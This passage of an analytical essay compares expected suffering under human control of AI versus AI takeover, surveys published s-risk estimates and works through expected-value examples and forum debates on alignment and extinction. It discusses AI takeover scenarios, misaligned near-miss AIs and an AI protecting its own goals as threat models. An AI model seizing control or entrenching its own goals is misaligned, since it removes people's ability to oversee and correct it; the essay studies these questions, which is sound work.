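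Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replies in the comments that this overlooks where most of the future's value would come from. He expects people and AIs to become much smarter, reflect on their values and change how they use resources. The vast majority of moral value would then come from those who deliberately tried to create it, because computers built to produce good experiences could produce far more of them than computers that ran an economy. The happiness of AIs doing ordinary work would hardly matter compared with how many resources went to agents who wanted to do good, as some humans already do.

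*What's the argument for why an AI future will create lots of value by total utilitarian lights?* gives reasons why AIs might want to create such value less than humans do. Human genes can hold only a limited amount of information, so evolution had to give people fairly general drives, which may have helped their empathy extend beyond those who were useful to them. AI training can instil much more specific drives. AIs may also train alongside very similar co-workers, and so never learn to care about different kinds of minds. Developers might overcome some of these problems by training AIs to be good successors to humanity, but wouldn't do so by default.

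Barnett's question changes if we count only suffering. A total utilitarian sees an unconscious AI civilization as an enormous loss because it contains no happiness, but someone with a suffering-focused view might consider it one of the best available outcomes. Greenblatt's argument could also apply to suffering, since someone who deliberately created suffering could produce far more of it than an economy would by accident. Human control would then look worse if more of its resources went to people who wanted others to suffer, even if humans were also much more likely than AIs to create happiness.

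### Average takeovers and narrowly avoided ones

One commenter responding to Davidson isn't confident that it would be good even if the US government, rather than a dictator, controlled the world with the help of advanced AI. The commenter argues that to decide whether solving alignment would help, we need to compare the average future under human control with the average future under AI control. People often ask instead what a wonderful future would require, and the answer usually includes human control.

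Another commenter thinks that comparing the average AI takeover with the average human-controlled future is slightly misleading. A little extra alignment work would prevent a takeover only where alignment would otherwise have narrowly failed. The AIs in those cases are more likely to have kept some human values, so the prevented takeovers may be better than average by human standards.

The takeovers that extra alignment work would prevent may be worse than average for suffering, because they include near misses, in which the AI almost shares human values. Suppose that 80% of takeovers are by AIs with alien goals and cause 10 units of suffering each, while the other 20% are near misses and cause 60 units each. The average takeover then causes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 units. If human control causes 30 units, it looks worse than the average takeover. But if extra alignment work prevents only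 the near misses, replacing one of them with human control reduces suffering by 30 units.

The result of the example would change if AIs that almost shared human values were usually kind. If their takeovers caused only 5 units of suffering each, preventing one would add 25 units. The average takeover would cause 9 units, so using the average would give an increase of 21 units, which is roughly right.

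The same distinction applies to human takeovers. Better protection for model weights would mostly prevent takeovers by people who steal them, while limits on executive power would mostly prevent takeovers by people who already run companies or governments. Even an exact estimate of the suffering from an average human takeover wouldn't be enough to evaluate either measure, because each prevents a different kind of takeover.

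## Published probability estimates side by side

We need probabilities to estimate how much suffering any of these measures would prevent. Researchers who study s-risks have mostly given theirs in words, calling one outcome "comparable" in probability to another, or "much less likely". The few numerical estimates are for related events, such as an AI catastrophe of any kind or a bug that reverses an AI's goals.

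### Two claims that seem to clash

In 2017, Sotala and Gloor wrote that s-risks are "of a comparable severity and probability as risks of extinction". In 2023, DiGiovanni wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide that "the worst s-risks seem much less likely" than risks such as human extinction. Both claims came from the same organization, which changed its name between the two publications, and neither included a numerical estimate.

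Much of the gap could come from the word "worst". The 2017 threshold is all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far, which a large civilization could exceed even if only a tiny fraction of its population suffered. Suppose someone holds these made-up beliefs about the future.

| Future | Probability | Suffering, as a multiple of Earth's past |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing replaces them | 10% | 0 |
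| Civilization never leaves the solar system | 60% | Less than 1 |
| It fills many galaxies, and one mind in a million suffers terribly | 20% | 1,000 |
| It fills many galaxies, and one mind in a hundred suffers terribly | 9% | 10 million |
| It fills many galaxies, and nearly every mind suffers terribly | 1% | 1 billion |

By the 2017 threshold, the last three rows are all s-risks, and their total probability is 30%, three times that of extinction. If only the last row counts as one of the worst s-risks, the probability of the worst s-risks is 1%, a tenth that of extinction. This person could agree with the guide and would think Sotala and Gloor were, if anything, too cautious.

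The guide's own definition gives a third answer, because it compares suffering with the amount we should expect. In this example, the expected amount is about 11 million times that of Earth's past, nearly all of it from the last row. The future with 1,000 times Earth's past suffering is then negligible, and the remaining two rows add up to 10%, exactly as likely as extinction. (This ignores the further condition that people must be able to influence the suffering.)

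But the threshold may not explain everything, because Sotala and Gloor also claimed that s-risks are comparable to extinction in severity. They argue that some fates are worse than death, citing a study in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients questioned said that being unable to get out of bed or needing a feeding tube to live would be worse than death. A civilization could suffer a similar fate if most of its members were miserable. In *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Sotala explained that this is the kind of outcome a classical utilitarian would consider worse than extinction. Under some moral views, a future with one galaxy in terrible pain and 500 happy ones would be better than extinction, though still well worth preventing.

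The 2017 claim is easy to reconcile with the guide if it means that all s-risks together are about as likely as extinction. If it covers only outcomes at least as bad as extinction, it probably conflicts with the guide.

Extinction and s-risks can also overlap. An AI that killed everyone and then built trillions of suffering workers would cause both. If an AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone and, after doing so, a 40% chance of causing astronomical suffering, the chance of both would be 4%. Someone who used "extinction" only for an empty universe would count that 4% only as s-risk.

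### Putting the two claims in the same units

We can express both claims as multiples of the probability of extinction by taking "comparable" to mean between a third and three times as likely as extinction, and "much less likely" to mean less than a tenth as likely. The table shows the results for three probabilities of extinction.

| Probability of extinction | All s-risks (Sotala and Gloor) | The worst s-risks (the guide) |
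|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3–3% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 3–30% | Under 1% |
| 30% | 10–90% | Under 3% |

Although the ranges are wide, we can use them to check whether the claims are compatible without knowing how likely extinction is. The worst s-risks can account for at most 30% of the total probability of s-risks if s-risks are a third as likely as extinction, and at most about 3% if they are three times as likely. Both seem possible, since extreme versions of most disasters are much rarer than mild ones.

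This conversion assumes that extinction means the same thing in both sources and that the probability of extinction didn't change between 2017 and 2023. It also depends on how I translated words into numbers, and other translations are possible.

### What the probabilities rest on

Sotala and Gloor argue that suffering risks have a substantial probability, in part because people often fail to use their ability to improve lives. They are responding to Bostrom, who wrote in 2003 that a civilization able to colonize space would probably also be able to give everyone in it a life worth living. When Sotala and Gloor wrote, an estimated 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food went to waste. New technology has also created suffering, as when better ships allowed traders to send nearly 12 million Africans across the Atlantic into slavery.

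Sotala made the same point in the Future of Life Institute interview. He sees no consistent worldwide trend towards less suffering, and thinks humanity may currently cause more suffering than happiness because of factory farming, though he calls this controversial. The guide's outlook is more hopeful. It cites better human health, growing concern for other beings and the possibility that cultivated meat, dairy and eggs will end demand for animal products. The history someone extrapolates from will depend on whether they expect digital minds to be treated like people or like chickens.

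Sotala and Gloor also appeal to the Anna Karenina principle, which holds that some undertakings succeed only if many things go right, so a single failure can ruin them. If a good future needed ten independent things to go right, and each had a 90% chance, the chance of success would be only 35%. A failed future would not necessarily contain suffering, because it could instead be empty.

Their third argument draws on the psychological finding that, on average, people never fully recover their well-being after becoming disabled, widowed or divorced, while the boost from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. If changes in a civilization were effectively random, the bad ones might therefore have a more lasting effect on well-being. This is reasonable for people with brains like ours, but designers could make digital minds that adapt differently to good and bad changes.

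These arguments make large-scale suffering plausible, but they don't show that it is about as likely as extinction, because Sotala and Gloor don't estimate how likely extinction is.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide mentions two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable. There is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have reasons to shape the future towards goals other than suffering. The guide responds to the second reason that agents with powerful technology could cause vast suffering without wanting it, if it helped them achieve something else. This response is convincing for suffering that is a side effect, but it gives little further reason to expect deliberate torture.

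A single probability for "s-risks" would obscure the fact that some considerations make one kind of s-risk less likely and another more likely. Shulman argues that even weakly benevolent civilizations would create more intense pleasure than intense suffering, which would make suffering less likely to outweigh happiness. But Sotala and Gloor point out that if civilizations can build minds optimized for suffering, they might do so to extort others, which makes astronomical suffering more likely.

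### Direct claims about s-risks

The table below lists claims about s-risks themselves, or about specific ways in which they could happen. None of them is a numerical probability.

| Source | Event | Condition | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far | None | Probability "comparable" to extinction |
| Some of Sotala's colleagues, as he described their views in 2018 | Extreme suffering, with no exact threshold | None | Perhaps more probable than extinction |
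| Sotala, 2018 | Same threshold as in 2017 | None | A "reasonable probability" |
| Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, 2023 | The worst s-risks | None | "Much less likely" than extinction |
| Baumann, 2021 | Someone carries out a large-scale threat | None | Very unlikely |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Some people inflict widespread cruelty | A superintelligence gives everyone a planet or galaxy without rules | Practically guaranteed |
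| Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, 2023 | An AI wants to increase suffering | Alignment fails | Unlikely for most possible failures |
| A forum commenter | People live under an AI that narrowly missed alignment and causes great suffering | Humans survive powerful AI | The most likely outcome |

Sotala declined to give a number in the interview, saying that "it's impossible to really give any probability estimates". When the interviewer described s-risks as low in probability, Sotala answered that some of his colleagues at the institute thought otherwise, but that this depended on many assumptions. He didn't name the colleagues or list the assumptions, so the remark shows only that opinions within the institute differed.

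The phrase "reasonable probability" is especially hard to convert into a number. Sotala uses it for one of three conditions that make a risk worth working on, along with severity and whether anything can be done about it. The interviewer's example of a risk that fails this condition is a stranger who demands a million dollars and threatens to simulate 10⁴⁰ suffering minds if you refuse. A probability of one in a thousand is far higher than the probability of that threat being carried out and might justify research, but few people would call it comparable to the probability of extinction.

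The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* makes the weaker argument that nobody can confidently rule out AI scenarios that go badly and involve large amounts of suffering. This claim is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%.

### Few estimates separate control from takeover

Most of these claims are about the future as a whole. One of the others is conditional on a superintelligence being given a particular instruction. The rest are conditional on alignment failing or on humans surviving, and either could happen with or without an AI takeover. We therefore can't use any of them to determine whether an s-risk is more likely under human control or after an AI takeover.

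The closest things to an answer are rankings, and they use different standards.

| Source | Comparison | Standard | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2014 | Human-inspired AI and rogue AI | Expected suffering | Left open; his made-up figures come out slightly worse for human-inspired AI |
| Davidson, 2025 | Human takeover and AI takeover | Ordinary human morality | Human takeover is plausibly worse |
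| A former member of the Center on Long-Term Risk | Human takeover and AI takeover | Expected value in general | Human takeover is probably better |
| Clifton, 2020 | Failures of cooperation between different kinds of agents | Harm from threats | Those between agents with human values may be particularly harmful |

Only Tomasik's ranking covers both human control in general and suffering from all sources. Davidson and the former member of the Center disagree, but neither of their rankings would settle which kind of takeover involves more suffering.

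In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni writes that futures with s-risks tend to be ones where typical human values have lost control. This does not by itself show that losing control is more dangerous than keeping it. Loss of control may account for more of these futures simply because it is likelier, just as a likelier outcome can contribute more to expected disvalue.

If the total probability of an s-risk is 4%, and three quarters of that comes from futures where human values have lost control, those futures contribute 3 percentage points and the others contribute 1. Dividing each contribution by the probability of that kind of future gives the conditional estimate, which is how likely an s-risk is if that kind of future occurs.

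| Probability that human values lose control | Probability of an s-risk if they do | Probability of an s-risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 2% |
| 75% | 4% | 4% |
| 90% | 3.3% | 10% |

In the last row, an s-risk is three times as likely if human values keep control. Someone very pessimistic about alignment could therefore accept the guide's claim and still think human control is more dangerous.

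The guide's category is also broader than AI takeover. It includes, for example, a civilization that settles space before people have reflected enough on their values. Humans or their descendants might still be giving the AI systems orders in that future. Counting such futures as human control would lower the three-quarters figure by an unknown amount.

### Numbers for related events

The available numbers are proxies, which measure something an s-risk estimate might need but not the s-risk itself.

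| Source | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of machine learning researchers, 2022 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median date of 2059 |
| Bates | An AI catastrophe | More likely than not that the risk is below 3% |
| A forum participant | A catastrophic sign flip in an AI's goals | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Another forum participant | An AI trained from scratch on the opposite of its intended goal kills everyone before anyone notices | Less than 1 in a million |
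| Survey on eternal punishment in six countries | Consistent supporters who would create a system of unbearable, eternal suffering if they could | 7–23%, depending on the country |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites a survey of machine learning researchers by Stein-Perlman and colleagues as evidence that people may build human-level AI this century. The median estimate for when machines will be able to do all human work was 2059. This estimate doesn't cover who will control those machines or whether anything will suffer. To estimate the probability of an s-risk, a researcher would also need the probabilities of human control and AI takeover, and the probability of an s-risk in each case.

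The survey on eternal punishment does cover suffering, but it measures what people say they want, and most of those people will never control a powerful AI. Multiplying the 7–23% by the probability of a human takeover would give the probability that a supporter takes over only if people who seize power are no more punitive than survey participants. The calculation would also assume that supporters would act on their answers.

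Bates's figure is closer to a median than an average. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 30%. The risk is then more likely than not to be below 3%, but the average is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 30% = 12.6%. An expected-value calculation would use the average, which here is more than four times the figure in the table.

### Splitting a catastrophe estimate between humans and AI

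An estimate of AI catastrophe is more useful for this comparison if it separates what people do with AI from what AI does on its own. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio invites readers to make such an estimate by assigning four probabilities: that a sufficiently powerful AI exists, that someone will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic, that someone's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, and that existing defences will protect us anyway. He asks readers to assume that society and its regulations don't change in relevant ways.

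Suppose a reader answers 80%, 50%, 30% and 90%. If misuse and misalignment are independent, the chance of at least one of them is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 65%. The probability of a catastrophe is then:

0.8 × 0.65 × (1 − 0.9) = 5.2%

Of this, 2.8 percentage points come from misuse alone and 1.2 from misalignment alone. The remaining 1.2 come from cases where both happen, which can't be assigned to humans or AI without knowing which ends up in power.

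The example assumes that defences work equally well against both dangers. If they stopped 95% of misuse but only 80% of misalignment, misalignment alone would account for 2.4 percentage points and misuse alone for 1.4, reversing the order. An estimator who expects new regulation would also have to adjust the result, since Bengio's questions assume there won't be any.

Even with a good estimate of each part, most of the work of estimating s-risks would remain. A terrorist who used AI to start a pandemic would cause a catastrophe by human misuse, but the suffering would be tiny by the standards of s-risks, and the terrorist might never control anything. To get an s-risk estimate from the 1.2 percentage points for misalignment, we would need the probability that the AI takes over and the probability that it then causes astronomical suffering. If these were 50% and 10%, the estimate would be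 0.06%.

### Disagreement about which minds can suffer

People with the same expectations about technology can reach very different probabilities if they disagree about what counts as suffering. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala contrasts his view with Tomasik's view that any kind of negative feedback might involve some suffering. If Tomasik is right, it might be impossible to build a system that learns from its mistakes without making it suffer a little.

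Sotala thinks pain and suffering can be separated. His example is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people still recognize pain but don't mind it. Brain injuries and some medications can cause it. He describes pain as a signal that draws attention to something, and suffering as not wanting to be aware of it. If he is right, designers might be able to build workers that notice and avoid damage without suffering. He admits he has no rigorous philosophical argument for his optimism and just finds it more intuitive.

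Two people might agree that there is a 20% chance that a future civilization will run astronomical numbers of simple worker programs without caring about their welfare. If one thinks there is a 90% chance that such programs can suffer severely and the other thinks there is a 5% chance, they would put the probability of an s-risk from this source at 18% and 1%. Those estimates differ by a factor of 18, whereas "comparable" and a third as likely differ by a factor of roughly three.

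Even if Tomasik is right, an s-risk might not be probable under every definition. Sotala and Gloor's definition requires severe suffering, and a program that suffers slightly whenever it makes an error might not qualify, however many copies exist. Sotala also suggests that future minds could be mostly happy and only occasionally angry or upset. Whether a galaxy of such minds counts as an s-risk depends on whether many small amounts of suffering add up to severe suffering.

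### Who makes the estimates

People who publish on s-risks are not a random sample of those who have thought about them. Sotala says the institute exists to find out how humanity can best reduce suffering, and that it took up s-risks partly because hardly anyone else was studying them. Someone who considered s-risks negligible would have had little reason to join.

This could make a minority opinion look like a consensus. Suppose 1,000 people think about the question and 100 conclude that s-risks are as likely as extinction. If half of those 100 go on to work on s-risks, but only one in 50 of the others does, the field will have 50 people who hold the view and 18 who don't. About 74% of the field would then hold the view, compared with 10% of the original group.

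Selection can't explain everything, since the guide's more cautious claim came from the same organization. People outside the field may also be biased. In online discussions, some people who dismiss s-risks are thinking mainly of an AI that fills the universe with torture, and they give milder disasters a higher probability.

### No track record

Nobody can check s-risk estimates the way we check weather forecasts, by seeing whether it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. No s-risk has happened, and one might begin only after people or AIs had settled other galaxies. People alive today might be able to check only a few of the forecasts above, including the survey's date for machines that outperform human workers.

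The absence of s-risks so far is only weak evidence that they are improbable, because nobody has had the technology to cause one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites factory farming as a precedent, a single development that plausibly caused a large share of all the suffering in Earth's history. But one precedent is not enough to determine how often such developments occur, or whether they would continue on other planets.

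The guide also warns that the probability of s-risks may be highly sensitive to factors that people today can't predict. It suggests focusing on persistent states, which would last for a very long time once the world entered them. One example is rule by an AI that protects its own goals. An estimator would then have to predict only which state the world will enter, not everything that happens afterwards. The estimator would still have to judge how much suffering each state would lead to, which the guide acknowledges could be very hard.

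## How the estimates change priorities

Someone who wants to reduce future suffering can try to influence whether humans keep control of AI or lose it, or try to make one of those outcomes less bad. Preventing an AI takeover reduces suffering only if human control would involve less of it, and the benefit depends on how much less. Making one outcome less bad helps regardless of which outcome is worse, and the benefit depends on how likely that outcome is and how much suffering it would contain.

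### A worked example

Tomasik's made-up figures add up to 210 units of suffering for a takeover and 228.2 for human control. If the probability of takeover is 30% and human control is the only other outcome, expected suffering is 0.3 × 210 + 0.7 × 228.2 = 222.74 units.

Suppose safety work lowers the probability of takeover from 30% to 29%. One percentage point of probability moves from takeover, with 210 units of suffering, to human control, with 228.2, so expected suffering rises by 0.01 × 18.2, or about 0.18 units. Suppose other work reduces suffering after a takeover by 1%, or 2.1 units. Because takeover has a 30% chance, expected suffering falls by 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63 units. The table shows how expected suffering changes with these totals, and with the two totals swapped.

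| Change | Takeover 210, control 228.2 | Takeover 228.2, control 210 |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point moves from takeover to control | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| Takeover becomes 1% less bad | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Human control becomes 1% less bad | −1.60 | −1.47 |

Swapping the two totals changes preventing takeover from harmful to helpful but barely affects the other two rows. Small changes to Tomasik's guesses would change which total is larger, so his figures are a poor guide to whether preventing takeover reduces suffering, though a better guide to whether making either outcome less bad would help.

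A larger gap between suffering after a takeover and under human control would change the order of priorities. If takeover would cause 210 units of suffering and human control only half as much, shifting one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control would reduce expected suffering by 1.05 units, while making takeovers 1% less bad would reduce it by 0.63.

The example doesn't show how hard any of these changes would be to make. Even with the swapped totals, preventing takeover would be the better use of money if lowering its probability by one percentage point cost less than about a quarter as much as making takeovers 1% less bad. Nobody has a good estimate of either cost. In *Discussion Thread*, a forum debate about whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures in which we survive, several participants thought that improving the future was important but hard. One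 argued that extinction is among the few events whose effects would clearly last. Another doubted that people can choose a superintelligence's values, or agree on any values to give it beyond those needed to keep it under control.

*Notes on risk compensation* describes how safety improvements can encourage more dangerous use of AI, which may cancel some or all of the benefit, or outweigh it. If developers heard that takeovers had become less harmful, they might take more risks. With the swapped totals, the probability of takeover would have to rise from 30% to more than 34% to cancel the benefit of making takeovers 1% less bad.

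### How moral weights change the result

So far the example has counted only suffering. Most people also value happiness, and they disagree about how much of it would make up for a given amount of suffering.

Suppose, again using invented numbers, that human control would produce 1,000 units of happiness and takeover only 100. The value of a future is its happiness minus its suffering, with the suffering multiplied by a moral weight. A classical utilitarian uses a weight of 1, while someone with a suffering-focused view might use 100. The table shows how much three changes would add to the expected value of the future. It uses Tomasik's original totals and assumes that extinction would leave no happiness or suffering, and that 30% of the futures in which humanity avoids extinction would end in takeover.

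| Change | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One percentage point moves from takeover to control | +8.8 | +7.2 | −9.2 |
| Takeover causes 1% less suffering | +0.6 | +6.3 | +63 |
| One percentage point moves from extinction to survival | +5.1 | −15 | −215 |

All three people agree on every probability and on how much happiness and suffering each future would contain. The classical utilitarian would give priority to preventing takeover, and would also want to prevent extinction. The person with a weight of 100 would rather make takeovers less bad, and would expect preventing either takeover or extinction to do harm. The person with a weight of 10 would see preventing takeover as good, because human control would produce so much more happiness, but would see survival as a whole as bad.

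Preventing takeover stops looking good when the weight on suffering reaches about 49, and preventing extinction does at about 3.3. In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor counts a view as focused on preventing bad outcomes if it treats reducing extreme suffering as much more important than creating the best possible happiness. He suggests a factor of 100, or maybe 1,000. He warns that such ratios mean little unless people say exactly which experiences they are comparing, because there is no single correct way to measure suffering or happiness.

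Experience is a limited guide here, because nobody has felt the most intense happiness or suffering that a digital mind could have. Many people find that their worst pains are much stronger than their greatest pleasures. This could be an accident of evolution, if natural selection worked more strongly against animals giving themselves endless pleasure than against endless pain. Engineers might then be able to create happiness as intense as any suffering. Alternatively, relieving agony may have an urgency that creating happiness lacks, however intense the happiness.

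The question of which outcome involves more suffering matters most to people who give suffering a high moral weight. If human control involved 210 units of suffering and takeover 228.2, rather than the reverse, moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control would be worth 9.2 instead of 8.8 to a classical utilitarian. For someone who gives suffering a weight of 100, the value would rise from −9.2 to +27.2. A suffering-focused person therefore has to judge which outcome involves more suffering before deciding whether to support preventing takeover, but a classical utilitarian can mostly ignore the question.

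Pessimism about future happiness can bring the two moral views closer together. Gloor estimates that futures with nearly as much happiness as possible are about 40 times less likely than futures in which civilization colonizes space but has far less happiness. If most of the 1,000 units came from those rare futures, a classical utilitarian who thought them even less likely than Gloor does would have less reason to care who was in control.

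### Whether alignment work reduces suffering

General alignment work affects both the probability of takeover and what happens if alignment fails. Gloor gives a reason to think this work reduces suffering. An AI that cared about suffering might still run simulations and use digital workers, but unlike an indifferent AI, it would give up some efficiency to run fewer or less detailed simulations and to make its workers happier.

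However, alignment work probably makes near misses more common among the failures. Suppose it lowers the probability of takeover from 30% to 29% but makes the average remaining takeover 1% worse. Even with the totals that favour human control, expected suffering would rise by about 0.48 units. If the work lowered the probability by the same amount but made the remaining takeovers 1% less bad, expected suffering would fall by about 0.84 units. Whether the work is good or bad in this example therefore depends on how it changes the takeovers that still happen.

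In 2018, Gloor judged that, overall, alignment work is "roughly neutral or slightly positive" for people who prioritize preventing bad outcomes if researchers pay little attention to the worst failures. He thought it would be strongly positive if researchers tried hard to avoid those failures. For example, a corrigible AI would give people more time to notice a flaw. An AI that acted on what its overseers would approve of after long thought would be less likely to follow a hasty instruction. He considered policies against racing to build AI especially valuable, because they would help on every moral view.

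In 2023 Gloor still thought it was hard to tell whether a bit more alignment work would increase or decrease s-risks, but he now considered the question less important. AI companies would try to align their systems even if every altruistic researcher stopped, so stopping wouldn't remove the danger of near misses. He also expected targeted work to have larger effects than general alignment work, whose benefits and harms partly cancel out. In the worked example, a one-percentage-point change in the probability of takeover changes expected suffering by 0.18 units in an unknown direction, while a 1% improvement in takeover outcomes reduces it by at least 0.63 units.

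This argument depends on targeted work having its intended effect. If researchers tried to make AI less spiteful but didn't affect the systems that later took over, the benefit would be zero, however much suffering was at stake.

### The cluelessness objection

MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, argues that AI safety work reducing s-risks usually reduces the risk of extinction as well. But in some futures where an AI kills everyone, there would be little suffering afterwards, because the AI would have no use for conscious minds and no one left to threaten. Preventing extinction in those cases could lead to a future with many more conscious beings, and so possibly more suffering. MichaelStJules calls this uncertainty "complex cluelessness", meaning that there are serious considerations on both sides and no good way to weigh them, and worries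 that it could apply to AI safety as a whole.

Forum user steve2152, who works on AI safety and declared a conflict of interest, replied by comparing the development of AI to throwing darts. The bullseye is an AI that does what people want, and nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity. Some other parts of the board represent AIs with distorted versions of human goals, which would be terrible. A dart that misses the board is an AI with a goal like making paperclips, which would probably create neither happiness nor suffering.

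Better aim could increase suffering if most darts would otherwise miss the board. Suppose each dart that hits the board outside the bullseye causes 50 units of suffering, each bullseye causes 5, and each miss causes none. The table shows the results for 100 darts.

| | Miss | Outer board | Bullseye | Total suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many misses, before practice | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2,050 |
| Many misses, after practice | 20 | 60 | 20 | 3,100 |
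| No misses, before practice | 0 | 90 | 10 | 4,550 |
| No misses, after practice | 0 | 70 | 30 | 3,650 |

steve2152 thinks developers will give AI goals at least vaguely related to what they want, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do something in particular and obvious techniques are enough to get that close. Further research would then mostly turn near misses into successes. He adds that this depends on the kind of AI he considers most likely, and that other designs might produce random goals even after reasonable efforts to prevent them.

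MichaelStJules isn't convinced that better aim would help, even if every dart hit the board. An AI with more human values might want to create more minds and might be easier to threaten, so a bullseye might cause much more than the table's 5 units.

The two also disagree about how far to trust research that nobody can test. In steve2152's example, two teams prepare to play a new board game. One studies the rules for an hour, while the other throws them away and watches television. Neither gets any feedback before the game starts, but the first team will probably win. This is a good reason to think about risks in advance. But the players know what counts as winning, whereas people who want to reduce suffering don't know whether they should prefer human control.

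MichaelStJules accepts that private research is mostly harmless but does not accept that publishing it must be good in expectation, because researchers with different values might use it in ways its author would regret. MichaelStJules also quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. When Muehlhauser investigates an AI-related project, he usually concludes that it is nearly as likely to do harm as good, so he mostly supports indirect work, such as building knowledge and training people. steve2152 replies that Muehlhauser works mainly on governance and that technical research might have fewer hidden downsides.

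Some of the disagreement is about where the burden of proof lies. Someone who followed steve2152's rule would continue a project with a clear and specific benefit unless they found a comparably clear and specific danger. MichaelStJules prefers a portfolio in which some projects offset the risks from others, and suggests testing how much the conclusions change under different assumptions.

In the worked example, suppose we have no idea whether human control would cause 50 units more suffering than takeover or 50 units less. Lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point could then add or remove half a unit of suffering. Making takeovers 1% less bad would still remove 0.63 units if they cause 210. So even if we don't know which outcome is worse, we can know that making either one less bad would reduce suffering, unless attempts to do so have side effects that are just as hard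 to predict.

### The dispute over preventing extinction

An asteroid that killed everyone would prevent both human control of AI and an AI takeover. To judge whether preventing such an event is good, we have to compare all the futures that could follow survival with a world without people. The best-known attempt is Brauner and Grosse-Holz's *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They extrapolated from the welfare of humans and animals alive today, but relied more on how future people might use their power.

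Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to share many of the values we would hold after careful thought, and to have the technology to act on them. They think even people with suffering-focused views have reasons to prefer human survival. Humans might relieve suffering on other planets, and if humans died out, another species might colonize space and treat other minds worse. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to encourage international cooperation and prevent smaller disasters that might leave a recovering civilization with crueller values.

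In a 2021 critique, DiGiovanni first objects to the assumption that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. If we also assume that we should simply add up happiness and suffering, then a world of wonderful, painless lives could be worse than one where huge numbers of people only suffer, as long as the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds this much harder to accept than the implications of a suffering-focused view.

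DiGiovanni's other objections are empirical. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimated that future people would devote 40 times as many resources to altruistic goals as to the opposite. DiGiovanni thinks we should assume at most ten times as many, since many well-meaning people would increase suffering by spreading life. With that change, their own estimate implies that humans would create more suffering than they relieve on other planets. He also considers a one-in-a-million chance that humans spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths. On average, this adds one Earth's worth of wildlife, so humans would have to do a great deal for wild animals here to make up for it.

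The argument about other species depends on p, the probability that another species colonizes space if humans die out, and x, how many times as much suffering it would cause as humans. Human survival reduces suffering only if p × x is greater than 1. If p is 50%, the other species would have to cause more than twice as much suffering as humans. It would also arrive later, perhaps by millions or billions of years, so it could reach less of the universe.

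Gloor estimates that a large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war has an 80–93% chance of delaying space colonization rather than preventing it. By the same formula, preventing such a catastrophe reduces suffering if the rebuilt civilization would cause at least 8–25% more suffering than ours. He thinks the rebuilt civilization would probably be worse, but tentatively doubts that this is enough to make preventing these catastrophes good on a suffering-focused view. He is more confident that helping humanity rebuild after a collapse would be bad on this view if it had no other effects.

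Nobody in this dispute recommends causing extinction. DiGiovanni argues against it because it would discredit efforts to reduce suffering, violate the wishes of people with other values and possibly increase the risk of other disasters. He also thinks that moral uncertainty and common sense count heavily against such extreme action. He claims that people concerned about the long-term future can reasonably work on something other than preventing extinction.

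### Five authors' credences

As part of a training programme, Pilz, Bergman and colleagues wrote a 2022 report criticizing Brauner and Grosse-Holz's conclusion. They committed to the critical side before doing much research, and most were new to the subject. At the end, each gave a personal probability that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value.

| Author | Credence |
|---|---|
| "ES" | 85% |
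| Bergman | 30% if nothing else changes; 75% for real efforts as a whole |
| Liew | 55%, assuming classical utilitarianism |
| Asim | 50% |
| Name withheld | 95% for extinction from AI; 75% for other causes |

These figures answer slightly different questions, so an average would be misleading. They also aren't probabilities that the future will be good, because someone could be 85% sure that preventing extinction has positive expected value and still think that most futures would be terrible, if they expected a few wonderful ones to outweigh the rest.

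Bergman's two figures differ because actual efforts to prevent extinction also have other benefits. He expects AI alignment to reduce s-risks, and work against pandemics may also prevent social collapse. If his two judgements were independent, there would be a 52.5% chance (0.7 × 0.75) that preventing an event like an asteroid strike is bad but preventing misaligned AI is good. He concludes that this would change little about what people concerned with the long-term future were doing at the time.

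### Leaving the decision to future people

Some people who are unsure about these moral questions argue that we should prevent extinction to keep our options open. Our descendants will know more, and could decide not to colonize space if they concluded that it would cause too much suffering.

Gloor replies that this option is available mainly in the futures where it would help least. If careful, compassionate people are in charge, they have probably avoided the worst outcomes already. If such people are in charge in 20% of futures, and those futures contain only 1% of expected suffering, leaving the decision to them could remove at most that 1%. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, a section of a philosophy thesis, also argues that the benefit is small.

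Gloor still gives the argument some weight. Later discoveries could reveal a great deal of suffering elsewhere that only a surviving civilization could relieve. And if many people eventually came to value happy futures more highly, that might be a sign that such futures were achievable.

Some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the balance of happiness and suffering in the far future. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* points out that even if creating happy people has little or no value, extinction would mean 7.6 billion premature deaths, based on the population when the paper was written. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, discusses theorists who think that humanity's existence has value apart from the welfare of future people. Someone with a suffering-focused view could accept either reason as part of a broader morality, though neither implies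 that the far future will contain little suffering.

### Which work suits which beliefs

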